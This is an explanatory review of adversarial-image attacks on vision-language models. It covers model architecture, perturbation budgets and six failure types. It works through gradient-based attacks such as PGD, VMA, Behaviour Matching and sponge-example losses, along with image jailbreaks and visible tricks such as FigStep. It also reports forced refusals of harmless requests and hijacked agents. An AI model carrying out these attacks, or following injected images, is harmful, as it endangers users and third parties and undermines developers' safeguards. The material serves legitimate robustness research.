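# Adversarial failures of vision-language models and whether they share a cause

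## How a vision-language model reads an image, and how the failures differ

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and operate software from screenshots. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered to make a model fail, often so slightly that a person comparing it with the original sees no difference. An attacker can use such an image to make the model comply with a harmful request, ignore its user's instructions, misdescribe the picture, disclose private data, refuse a harmless question or produce an answer thousands of words long.

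Nobody has settled whether these failures have a common cause. This question is easily confused with whether a single method of attack can produce every failure. One method could exploit several different defects, so its success would not show that a single defect in the models lies behind all the failures.

Adversarial examples were first found in image classifiers, networks that give a picture one label from a fixed list. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change that would flip a label, and for every network and picture they tried, they found one that the eye could hardly detect. In the early debate about causes, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that plain linear classifiers had the same problem, which many people had taken for a flaw of deep networks in particular. Attacks on vision-language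 models followed in 2023. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used altered images to easily draw profanity and other toxic text from open models, whereas the best text-only attack they tested had succeeded in about 8% of attempts on Vicuna, a language model with safety training. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) describe other attacks published within the same year, in which Qi and colleagues jailbroke models with a single image, Fu and colleagues made models invoke tools that the user had not asked for, and Dong and colleagues got Google's Bard to misdescribe pictures.

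### From pixels to the first word

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, has an unusually simple design that shows the steps well. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a man in a yellow shirt, with a question about the shirt's colour and a request for a single word or phrase. The answer should be "Yellow".

Software first scales the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels. Each pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, so the model receives 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 numbers and nothing else about the photograph.

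The vision encoder, here a version of a network called CLIP, turns these numbers into a list of vectors. In this model, it divides the picture into a 24 × 24 grid of patches and produces one vector for each, 576 in total (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). Each patch has 14 × 14 pixels and therefore 588 values. The encoder multiplies these values by a learned matrix, adds a code for the patch's position, and passes the result through a stack of layers that combine information across patches. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures to move each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions (Vo, *From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). This training objective does not reward resistance to adversarial pictures.

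The projector then converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can process. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes the first LLaVA, which uses a single matrix for this, while LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network. The LLaVA-1.5 projector outputs 576 visual tokens, which are vectors of the same length as the ones that represent words in the language model.

The language decoder, in this case Vicuna, splits the question into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. It then processes the visual and text tokens as one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL, a later model, where the patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token". The difference that matters to an attacker is that a text token has to come from a fixed vocabulary, while a visual token can take any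 value that some picture produces.

In the decoder, earlier tokens influence each new token through attention. A layer computes three vectors from every token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with each available key, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, and applies the softmax function, which turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then averages the values using those weights. Suppose two words and one visual token get the scores 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If a change in the pixels raises the visual token's score to 3, its weight rises to 67% and the words' weights fall to 24% and 9%. The formula is the same for visual and textual tokens, and *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025)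 centres its analysis on this point.

After the last layer the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For the photograph, "Yellow" might get 0.9 and "Gold" 0.04. The model outputs the likeliest token, or draws one at random by these odds, appends it to the sequence and repeats the whole computation until a special end token comes up. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product:

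P(answer | image, prompt) = P(t₁ | image, prompt) × P(t₂ | image, prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | image, prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

The probability of each token in the answer depends on the image and on the tokens already written. The opening of an answer is therefore valuable to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues found that a model whose answer starts with harmful text goes on to produce more of it without further help.

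Newer models mostly keep the three parts and change the details. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 cuts an 896 × 896 image into 4,096 patches and averages these down to 256 visual tokens. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that Qwen3-VL accepts images at their native resolution. It also adds visual information from three levels of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the decoder, so a change in the pixels can reach the decoder by more than one route.

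Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that most developers still start from a pretrained encoder, but that Kimi K3's developers trained theirs from scratch along with the decoder, and that recent models from Google's Gemma team and Thinking Machines Lab have no encoder. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained encoder-free models and found that the early decoder layers took over the encoder's work. In one model, the share of attention going to visual tokens in layer 12 rose from 0.217 to 0.645 during a short stretch of training, while the error on image tasks dropped sharply.

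It is unclear how common encoder-free models will become. Chen and colleagues extrapolate that these models will match encoder-based ones at a training budget of about 10²² operations, far below what flagship models use. Brown and colleagues trained models with up to 2.9 × 10²² operations and found that the encoder-free ones still did worse at answering questions about images. The two groups used different architectures and measures, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Either way, encoder-free models are already exceptions to any explanation of adversarial failures that relies on models sharing the same few encoders.

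### The perturbation budget and the attacker's access

Most attack studies limit how much the attacker may change each pixel value, because making a model misdescribe a photograph would prove little if the attacker could change the photograph freely. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. If x is the original image and x′ the adversarial one, then ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where the left-hand side is the largest change to any value. A budget of 8/255 lets each of the 338,688 values in the example move up or down by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range.

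The budget allows only a small change to each value, but each can still take up to 17 settings. Across all 338,688 values, that allows as many as 17 to the power of 338,688 different pictures, a number with more than 416,000 digits. They all look much the same to a person, and the attacker needs only one that makes the model fail.

How an attacker finds an adversarial input depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show whether raising or lowering each pixel value makes the desired answer more likely. Jain and colleagues treat such attacks as a measure of the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs, as with a commercial product. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows one part of the model, typically a public vision encoder, but not the rest. Of the 65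 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box, 4 assume grey-box, and 9 mix several levels.

Many black-box attacks rely on transfer, in which the attacker makes an adversarial image for a freely available model and hopes that it also works on the target. In an early test on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that digits altered to fool a simple linear classifier also fooled two larger networks in 36% and 27% of cases, while random noise of the same strength fooled neither. Digits made for one of the larger networks fooled the other in only 7% to 20% of cases. Transfer also bears on whether failures share a cause, because an image that works on two unrelated models suggests that they have some weakness in common.

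### Who attacks whom

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two attackers. A malicious user attacks the model in their own session, usually to get something the developer trained it to withhold. Most jailbreaks are of this kind. A malicious third party takes no part in the session, but plants material that someone else's assistant will process, as in most hijackings. Carlini and colleagues give the example of planted material that directs an assistant with access to its user's email to send the emails out.

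How much a small budget matters depends on whether the attacker is the user or a third party. A user who wants to jailbreak a model has nobody to hide the image from and can upload any picture, so a small budget is useful mainly for showing how fragile the model is. A third party needs a picture that looks ordinary. They also seldom know what the user will ask, so they need a universal image, which is one adversarial image that works with many prompts. An experiment in which the attacker knows the prompt in advance is therefore realistic for a jailbreak, but it gives a hijacker information they usually wouldn't have.

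### Six failures

Definitions vary between authors, and *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus even on what "robustness" and "safety" mean for these models. It helps to ask what each failure violates and who it harms.

| Failure | What the image makes the model do | What this violates | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
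| Jailbreak | Comply with a request that its safety training teaches it to refuse | The developer's safety rules | People against whom someone uses the output |
| Hijacking | Follow the attacker's instructions in place of the user's | The user's control of the assistant | The user |
| Hallucination | State something that the image or the facts do not support | Accuracy | Whoever relies on the answer |
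| Privacy leakage | Disclose personal or confidential information to someone who should not have it | Confidentiality | The person or organisation concerned |
| Forced refusal | Decline a harmless request | Availability | The user, and the operator of the service |
| Sponge example | Produce a very long answer and so waste computation | Availability and cost | The operator, and users who have to wait |

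Hallucination also happens without an attacker, but only hallucination caused by an adversarial image matters here. In forced refusal, which some papers call denial of service, the image makes the model refuse requests it should answer, the reverse of a jailbreak. A sponge example keeps the model writing, whatever the content, by making the end token improbable.

Some attacks fit two rows. In 2024 Gu and colleagues showed that one adversarial image could jailbreak a large population of AI agents, spreading from agent to agent as they interacted. Jiang and colleagues list this as a jailbreak, while Jain and colleagues list it with the attacks that take control of a model away from its user. Both are right, because the agents do what their safety training forbids and do so for someone other than their user.

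The usual measure for all six is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. The rate depends on the test used to judge success. Carlini and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if a chosen toxic word appeared anywhere in the output. Wang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, apply a written criterion to each answer, because an answer can open with the words the attacker wanted and still end in a refusal. Their tests are also narrower than the definitions in the table. For hallucination, they asked about an object that was in the picture and counted a denial as a success, so the test would not have detected an invented object.

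A success rate also needs a baseline. In the same experiments, LLaVA complied with 42.77% of the harmful requests in one collection when the image was unperturbed, so the attack accounts only for the increase above that figure.

### Three meanings of "shared cause"

The six failures could share an attack objective. Each ends in some text, so an attacker can write down the text that would count as a failure and search for an image that makes it probable. Wang and colleagues tested this on four open models, changing only the target and keeping the method the same, and obtained all six failures. This is solid evidence that one method can produce all six in white-box attacks on those models, but it doesn't show whether the failures share a cause, because the result would be the same whether the models had one defect or six.

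In their tests, jailbreaks with a budget of 4/255 succeeded least often against DeepSeek-VL, but in two of the three hijacking tests the attack succeeded least often against LLaVA. If a single flaw caused both failures, we would expect the same model to be the most resistant to both. This is only weak evidence against a shared flaw, because the jailbreak and hijacking tests differ so much.

A stronger claim is that the failures share a weak component, and the vision encoder is the obvious candidate. The natural test is to replace only the encoder with a more robust one and see how many of the failures become rare. The modified model must still do well on unaltered images, because a model that cannot make out images at all would also be immune to adversarial ones. Even if the replacement works, the encoder may not have been the cause of every failure it prevents. In an encoder-based model,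 every image the attacker sends passes through the encoder, so a more robust one could stop attacks that exploit a weakness elsewhere, such as in the decoder's safety training. Encoder-free models provide a further check. If the same failures occur in them just as readily, a pretrained encoder cannot be the whole explanation.

Jain and colleagues trace attacks to recurring weaknesses in the encoder, the alignment of images with text, attention, and the model's readiness to follow instructions. They conclude that successful attacks often exploit several of these at once. In their view, hardening the encoder mainly protects against false descriptions and does less to prevent failures in how the model handles instructions. This is evidence against a single weak component, but the survey provides little evidence about privacy leaks because it covers them only where the original papers framed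 them as adversarial attacks.

The strongest claim is that all six failures involve the same change inside the model, such as a shift of attention from the user's words to a few visual tokens. To support it, researchers would have to find that change in every kind of failure, but not when they add random noise of equal strength to the same images. They would also have to show that undoing the change restores the normal answer, and that producing it artificially causes the failure without an adversarial image. Correlation alone would be weak evidence, because every successful attack changes the output probabilities and must therefore change something inside the model.

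Jailbreaks and forced refusals are hard to explain with a single cause, because the same method can produce either one depending on the target text. If adversarial images switched off what the model learned in safety training, that would explain why refusals disappear, but not why a model refuses to answer a harmless question.

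## How a perturbed image dictates the answer

Most white-box attacks on vision-language models begin with a piece of text. The attacker writes down a target answer, such as a refusal or a false statement, and searches the images within the perturbation budget for the one that makes this answer most probable:

x′ = arg max P(target | image, prompt), subject to ‖image − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, and "arg max" stands for the image at which the probability is highest.

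Long targets are harder to reach because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the whole target has a probability of 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. If each has a probability of 0.9, the whole target's probability falls to 0.12.

Those odds apply when the model draws each token at random. When it always outputs the most likely token (greedy decoding), the target appears in full as long as each of its tokens is more likely than any alternative. A 20-token target would meet this condition if each token had a probability of 0.6, even though the chance of drawing all 20 at random is only about 0.00004. One token that is less likely than an alternative still spoils the answer, and a longer target has more places where this can happen.

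Attackers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum:

log P(target) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + log P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) + …

Every term also depends on the image and the prompt. The negative of this sum is the cross-entropy loss, which developers minimise when training a language model. A token with a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to this loss and a token with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9, so the least likely tokens have the most influence on the search.

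### Teacher forcing and projected gradient descent

An attacker might want the model to answer "The shirt is green" about the photograph of the man in the yellow shirt. The model normally answers "Yellow" and stops, so it never reaches the point where "green" could come next. Teacher forcing solves this by feeding the target's words to the decoder. The attacker then reads off the probability of each word in turn: "The" after the prompt, "shirt" after "The", and so on up to the end token. Because the attacker knows the whole target in advance, a single pass through the model gives all of these probabilities. They change smoothly with the pixels, unlike the choice of a token, so the attacker can compute gradients.

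The drawback of teacher forcing is that it scores each token as if the model had already produced all the earlier ones correctly. If the real answer opens with "A" instead of "The", the model is continuing from text that the search never tested, and it may not produce the rest of the target. Errors in the first few tokens therefore do the most damage.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) improves the image in small steps. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient g of log P(target) with respect to the pixels, working backwards through the decoder, the projector and the vision encoder. Developers use the same backward computation to adjust a model's weights during training. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

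xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ))

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same step α. This suits a budget that limits each value separately, because changing one value doesn't reduce how far the others can move. The clip operation, the projection that gives the method its name, returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. With a budget of 8/255, a value that starts at 120 must stay between 112 and 128. If the step is 2 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays at 128 until the gradient changes direction.

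The attacker has to recompute the gradient after every step because the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. At the end, they round the pixel values to whole brightness steps, since ordinary image files store nothing finer.

### One image for many prompts

An image optimised for one prompt may do nothing when the user asks a different question. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, dealt with this by adding up the loss over a large set of prompts C:

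x′ = arg min Σ L(image, c, B(c)), summed over all prompts c in C

B is the behaviour the attacker wants, written as a rule that assigns a target output to every prompt, and L is the cross-entropy loss of that target under teacher forcing. The method, called Behaviour Matching, minimises this loss with PGD. The rule can assign the same sentence to every prompt or build the target from the prompt, for example by copying the user's text into a command that emails it to someone.

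Because the sum covers many prompts, the search favours pixel changes that work for most prompts, including ones it has not used. Bailey and colleagues took their prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions, and tested the images on 1,000 others they had held back. They attacked a version of LLaVA and counted a success only if the output matched the target exactly. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, one image made the model produce the chosen sentence for 94% of the unseen instructions, but with a limit of 2/255 they found no image that worked.

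Some behaviours are hard to write down as a list of prompts and answers. Bailey and colleagues wanted a model to answer as if the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome, which affects questions about nearby rivers and landmarks as well as about the tower itself. A written instruction produces this behaviour easily. Their second method, Prompt Matching, therefore runs the model with the instruction in the prompt, records the probabilities it gives to every possible next token, and searches for an image that produces the same probabilities without the instruction. For each position i in the answer, the loss is

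Lᵢ = −Σ q(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

where q(v) is the probability of v with the instruction and p(v) its probability with the adversarial image.

The full set of probabilities matters because the instruction leaves the wording of most answers unchanged. The model names Washington as the capital of the United States with or without the instruction, so the text of that answer gives the search no information. But the instruction might raise the probability of "Rome" in that answer from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the search can use that difference.

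Making an image imitate an instruction was much harder than making it force a fixed sentence. With no limit on the pixel changes, the best image produced answers consistent with the move to Rome on 85% of 20 test questions. With changes limited to 8/255, that rate fell to 5%, compared with 99% success for the fixed sentence.

### The Vision-language model Manipulation Attack

Wang and colleagues produced all six failures with the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA), which keeps the target-likelihood objective but changes how the search updates the image. They first tried PGD on LLaVA with random pairs of prompts and images, but could not find images that controlled the output precisely. One reason they give is that an image classifier produces one set of probabilities, whereas an answer depends on a long chain of them, and small errors at each step can leave the search stuck at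 an image that no small change improves. They also blame clipping, which abruptly cuts off an update when a value reaches its limit.

VMA removes the clipping by describing each pixel value with a new variable z:

x′ = low + σ(z) × (high − low), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

"Low" and "high" are the limits that the budget sets for that value. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the attacker can change z freely while the pixel value stays within those limits. For the value that starts at 120 with limits of 112 and 128, z = 0 gives 120, z = 2 gives about 126.1 and z = 4 gives about 127.7. As z increases, the value approaches 128 but never reaches it.

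The other change is momentum, borrowed from Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. VMA moves each value in the direction of a running average of its recent gradients, so a single misleading gradient has little effect. It also divides the step by the square root of the average squared gradient. Steps are then smaller for values whose gradients keep reversing and larger for values whose gradients keep the same sign.

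Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on Phi3, an open model from Microsoft. Plain PGD succeeded in 71% of cases and needed 104 steps on average. The new variable alone raised the success rate to 79% and cut the average to 71 steps. Momentum alone reached 88% with 45 steps, and both changes together reached 96% with 26 steps.

PGD was slower and less reliable on Phi3, but it mostly worked. Bailey and colleagues also used it to get nearly perfect control of a LLaVA model, though a single image took up to 12 hours of computing. The difficulty that Wang and colleagues had with LLaVA probably came more from the search than from any resistance in the model. Reports that an attack has failed therefore call for caution, because a better search may succeed on the same model.

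To test how much control VMA gives, Wang and colleagues combined 5 prompts, 10 images and 10 target sentences unrelated to the images. For one target, the models were supposed to output the name of an academic conference when asked to describe the image. Across LLaVA, Phi3, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL, the attack succeeded in about 90% of cases, with rates for individual prompts ranging from 78% to 100%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Bailey and colleagues, because the criterion Wang and colleagues list for this task is GPT-4o's judgment of whether the target has manipulated the answer, which is looser than an exact match.

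The target text can be meaningless. In another test, Wang and colleagues used strings of random tokens as targets for 874 Van Gogh paintings, with the idea that artists could protect their work from AI models this way. At 4/255, models asked to describe the altered paintings gave answers unrelated to the request for 78% to 90% of them, depending on the model. An explanation of adversarial failures therefore cannot rely only on behaviours that the models learned in training, such as complying or refusing, because it also has to cover text that no user would want.

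VMA needs white-box access, and its images seldom work on models with a different architecture. Wang and colleagues also found that longer targets are harder to produce, which is expected because a target's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

### Forced refusals

Forcing a refusal is one of the simplest uses of the objective, because the target is short and most models already produce such sentences. Wang and colleagues took 161 image-question pairs from MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, keeping only pairs that most of the models normally answer. Their target was a standard opening such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide". GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was a refusal.

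| Budget | DeepSeek-VL | LLaVA | Qwen2-VL | Phi3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered image) | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 4/255 | 88.2% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 96.9% |
| 8/255 | 97.5% | 99.4% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 97.5% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 100% |

Even at the lowest refusal rate for 4/255, DeepSeek-VL refused 142 of the 161 questions. The baseline is close to zero, so the attack caused nearly all of the refusals.

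Wang and colleagues print 12 examples of the reasons the models gave, with three questions put to each of the four models. Phi3 cited a rule every time, and once declined to add 9 and 3 because this "goes against responsible AI practices". The other three models cited no rules and claimed that the picture was unclear or that information was missing, even when the equation was plainly legible. The judge counted both kinds of answer as refusals.

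The attack apparently forces the opening of the answer, and each model then completes the sentence in a way that fits. If the images worked by triggering the caution that models learn for harmful requests, more of the answers would probably mention rules or safety. Twelve examples are too few to settle this, but they suggest that an image can force a refusal without triggering that caution.

In these tests the attacker knew the question in advance. A third party who wants to make an assistant useless would need an image that works with many questions. Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) show in *Answer It or Not?* that an image can even change a model's answers to some questions without affecting others. To protect people in photographs, they want a model to answer "Unknown" when someone asks about a woman's age, but to answer normally when someone asks whether there is a building in the picture.

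One part of their objective makes "Unknown" likely for intrusive questions, and another keeps the original answers likely for ordinary ones. During the search, they also alter the vectors of the intrusive questions to make "Unknown" less likely, so the image has to be effective on harder versions of each question. A small classifier checks that the altered questions still count as intrusive.

Bai and colleagues tested this on 200 photographs with BLIP-2, an older open model, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. BLIP-2 answered "Unknown" to 93.0% of the intrusive questions and gave nearly the same answer as before to 92.4% of the ordinary ones. When earlier methods were optimised on intrusive questions alone, the best at forcing "Unknown" reached 91.3% but preserved only 55.3% of the ordinary answers. The search used a fifth of the intrusive questions and a twentieth of the ordinary ones,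 so most test questions were new.

The model still answers ordinary questions about these perturbed images correctly, so the perturbation cannot just be destroying the model's representation of them. Its effect depends on the question, which means it must arise partly where the model combines the image with the text.

### Sponge examples

A sponge example only has to keep the end token improbable, not produce a particular sentence. If the model samples its tokens and the end token has probability p at every step, the average answer is 1/p tokens long. Lowering p from 1% to 0.01% lengthens the average answer from 100 tokens to 10,000. Under greedy decoding, the answer continues as long as some other token is more likely than the end token.

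Attacks that raise a model's energy use are older than vision-language models. In 2021 Shumailov and colleagues made inputs that did this to translation and vision models, and in 2022 Chen and colleagues did it to small captioning models by delaying the end token. In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) extended the attack to larger models. They found that energy use and response time grow roughly in line with the number of tokens generated, so they tried to make the answers longer.

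Their loss has three parts. The first is the average probability of the end token over all positions in the answer:

L₁ = (1/N) Σ P(end token at position i)

They argue that lowering the probability of stopping is not enough, because a model that writes the same words as before also tends to stop in the same place. The second part therefore pushes the token probabilities at each position towards a uniform distribution, so that the model departs from its usual wording. The third makes the decoder's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes for each token, more varied across the answer.

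With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and output capped at 512 tokens, the average caption for photographs from the standard MS-COCO collection grew from 10 to 319 tokens on BLIP and from 64 to 140 on InstructBLIP. Across four models, the answers became 7.87 times as long. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

Gao and colleagues also tried each part of the loss alone on BLIP-2, where the normal caption had about 9 tokens. Suppressing the end token raised this to 119, but flattening the probabilities raised it to 140 without specifically targeting the end token. All three parts together gave 227. The attack was designed only to waste computation, but it also caused hallucination. On BLIP, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture rose from 11% to 80%. The length itself could explain this, since a model that has already described everything in a picture has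 to invent something or repeat itself.

VMA can make answers even longer. Wang and colleagues used it to try to delay the end token until the model had produced 10,000 tokens, and more than 70% of attempts succeeded at a perturbation size of 4/255. LLaVA normally described a picture of a cat on a blue armchair in 74 tokens, which took 4.27 seconds. With the adversarial version of the picture, it produced 10,000 tokens in 906.76 seconds. The answers from Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL started with a sensible description and then repeated the same few characters.

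In *LingoLoop Attack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) caused this kind of repetition on purpose. They found that the token that ends an answer is much more likely after punctuation than after an adjective, so their attack suppresses that token most strongly where an answer would naturally stop. It also shrinks the decoder's hidden states, because they had noticed that these were small and uniform when answers were repetitive. When they relaxed the limit on output length, Qwen2.5-VL-3B produced up to 367 times as many tokens as it did with unaltered images.

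In *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write text prompts that make the target model give long answers. The number of tokens in an answer has no gradient, so they used reinforcement learning, with answer length as the reward. They then searched for an image whose visual tokens resemble the word vectors of the best prompt. This second stage uses the weights of the vision encoder and projector but needs no gradients from the decoder. They describe the attack as grey-box, although the first stage has to run the decoder and look up its word vectors.

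They compared their images with those of Gao and colleagues on 100 photographs, using a budget of 8/255 and a cap of 1,024 tokens. The table gives the average length of the answers.

| Model | Unaltered | Random noise | Verbose Images | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 158 | 145 | 809 | 1,024 |
| LLaVA | 108 | 109 | 519 | 1,024 |
| InstructBLIP | 12 | 11 | 1,004 | 1,014 |
| BLIP-2 | 8 | 8 | 933 | 1,024 |

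Luo and colleagues report that answers became 122 times as long on BLIP-2 and 6.5 times as long on Qwen2-VL. These multiples are a poor guide to which model is weaker, because both models reached the length cap and BLIP-2's normal answers are shorter. For the same reason, the multiple of 367 that Fu and colleagues report does not show that their attack is three times as strong as Luo and colleagues' attack. The share of answers that reach a stated cap is a better measure.

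The success of matching visual tokens to a prompt is surprising. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tried in 2023 to hide instructions in images in a similar way, and Bailey and colleagues confirmed in informal tests that the visual tokens never got close enough to the words to have much effect, so they designed Prompt Matching to imitate the model's output instead. Luo and colleagues may have succeeded because their goal was easier. Their search could use any text that produced long answers, whereas an image that carries a particular instruction has to preserve that instruction's meaning.

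Newer work tests whether a sponge example still works when the user asks something else. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) reports that all the methods it compares reach the token limit on the prompt used in the search. On new prompts, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, its own method produces more than 6,000 tokens on average by also increasing attention from the answer to the image, while the older methods produce far fewer.

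The damage depends on the operator's cap on answer length. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that the attack by Fu and colleagues reaches this cap but does not exceed it. A low cap limits the cost of each query, though it also cuts off long answers that users want. Delay can matter more than cost in applications such as driving. The survey describes an attack that hides a trigger in a driving model, so that a certain pattern of reflections in the camera image leads to abnormally long answers.

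### What control of the output leaves open

Sponge examples, which are images perturbed to lengthen a model's answers, show that nearly opposite changes inside the decoder can cause the same failure. Gao and colleagues made the hidden states more varied, and this part of their loss alone lengthened BLIP-2's captions from 9 to 104 tokens. Fu and colleagues also produced longer answers, but by making the hidden states smaller and more uniform.

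An attacker with white-box access to a model can control its output and so cause many failures. But the search for a perturbation accepts any pixel change that makes the target output more likely, so it can exploit a different weakness for each model, prompt and target. These attacks therefore do not yet show that the failures share a defect.

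## Jailbreaks: images that undo a refusal

The search for an adversarial image needs a target text, but an attacker who wants a model to explain something forbidden usually can't write the explanation themselves. Attackers therefore target only the opening of the answer, typically a sentence that agrees to help and restates the request, and the model then generates the rest.

### Why the opening is enough

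Leaving aside answers that comply without such an opening, the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(agreeing opening) × P(harmful continuation | agreeing opening)

Suppose a model begins its response to a harmful request by agreeing once in 1,000 attempts, and 80% of those responses go on to provide harmful content. The model then complies 0.08% of the time. An image that raises the probability of an agreeing start to 90% raises compliance to 72%, even if it doesn't affect what the model writes after that.

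Once a model has started a harmful answer, it is likely to continue because language models learn to write consistent text, and a list usually follows a sentence that announces one. Most refusals in safety training begin at the first word, so the model is rarely trained to stop partway through an answer.

Measurements inside the models fit this account. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal signal from the decoder's hidden state at the last token of the input. When they paired typed requests that Qwen3-VL-8B refused with ones it answered, the refused request had the higher signal in 93% of pairs. Much of the decision to refuse can therefore be detected before the model begins its answer.

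Ideally, Bailey and colleagues would have used answers from a version of the same language model without safety training as their targets. An attacker may not have that version, so the researchers used opening lines that agree to the request, taken from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. In their tests, the attacked model often continued past the target and carried out the request.

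### The first jailbreak images

The first jailbreak images date from 2023. Carlini and colleagues measured success by toxic words in the model's output, so their result didn't show that an image could make a model comply with many kinds of harmful request.

Qi and colleagues came closer to showing this in the same year. They optimised one image to make a small collection of harmful text more probable, and the image then weakened the model's refusals in general. This differs from forcing a chosen sentence, because the text did not consist of answers to the later requests. The image must have changed something broader than the probability of those particular words.

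### How often perturbed images succeed

Wang and colleagues used their attack, VMA, to control how the model's answer began. They tested it on AdvBench and on MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful requests with related pictures. The table gives the percentage of attempts that GPT-4o judged successful.

| Requests and budget | LLaVA | Qwen2-VL | Phi3 | DeepSeek-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, unaltered image | 42.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
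| AdvBench, 4/255 | 97.1 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 88.1 |
| AdvBench, 16/255 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 88.4 |
| MM-SafetyBench, unaltered image | 40.0 | 14.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| MM-SafetyBench, 4/255 | 90.4 | 87.1 | 89.6 | 80.8 |
| MM-SafetyBench, 16/255 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 91.4 | 85.7 |

On AdvBench, the perturbation accounts for about 54 of LLaVA's 97 points of compliance, but for nearly all of the other three models' compliance. Good behaviour with ordinary images did not predict resistance to perturbed ones. Phi3 was among the two models that refused most reliably on AdvBench without a perturbation, but it was the least reliable with a perturbation of 4/255.

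Bailey and colleagues tested jailbreaks on a LLaVA model built on LLaMA-2, a language model with safety training. They judged its answers to 100 unseen requests by hand and counted a jailbreak as successful if the model made a reasonable effort to comply.

| Input | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 4% |
| Perturbation up to 1/255 | 10% |
| Perturbation up to 2/255 | 8% |
| Perturbation up to 4/255 | 76% |
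| Perturbation up to 8/255 | 92% |
| Perturbation up to 16/255 | 92% |
| Perturbation up to 32/255 | 90% |
| No limit on the perturbation | 64% |
| Optimised text, no image | 82% |

With 100 requests, the figures for 1/255 and 2/255 are too close to the baseline to show much of an effect. The jump comes between 2/255 and 4/255, as it did when the attack forced the model to output a fixed sentence.

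The search must have missed a better image when success fell to 64% without any limit, because the attacker could still use every image available under the limits. Bailey and colleagues examined the failures and suspected overfitting to the proxy target, because the model reproduced the agreeing sentence exactly but did not go on to answer the request. This can happen with a short target because the loss measures only the opening, so an image can make the opening certain while making a useful continuation less likely.

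The text attack's results also fit the explanation based on short targets. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on jailbreaks but only 13.5% of the time when the model had to output one exact sentence and nothing else. Any wording that leads to compliance is enough for a jailbreak, so an attack can work without precise control over the output.

### Jailbreaks that anyone can see

Some jailbreaks need no hidden perturbation. In FigStep, which Gong and colleagues introduced in 2023, the attacker rewords a harmful request to invite a list as the answer and puts the text in an image. The typed prompt can then be harmless.

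An attacker can also split a request so that neither half is harmful alone. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking how to make "this product" with a picture of a weapon. Shayegani and colleagues combined the two approaches by pairing harmless text with adversarial images.

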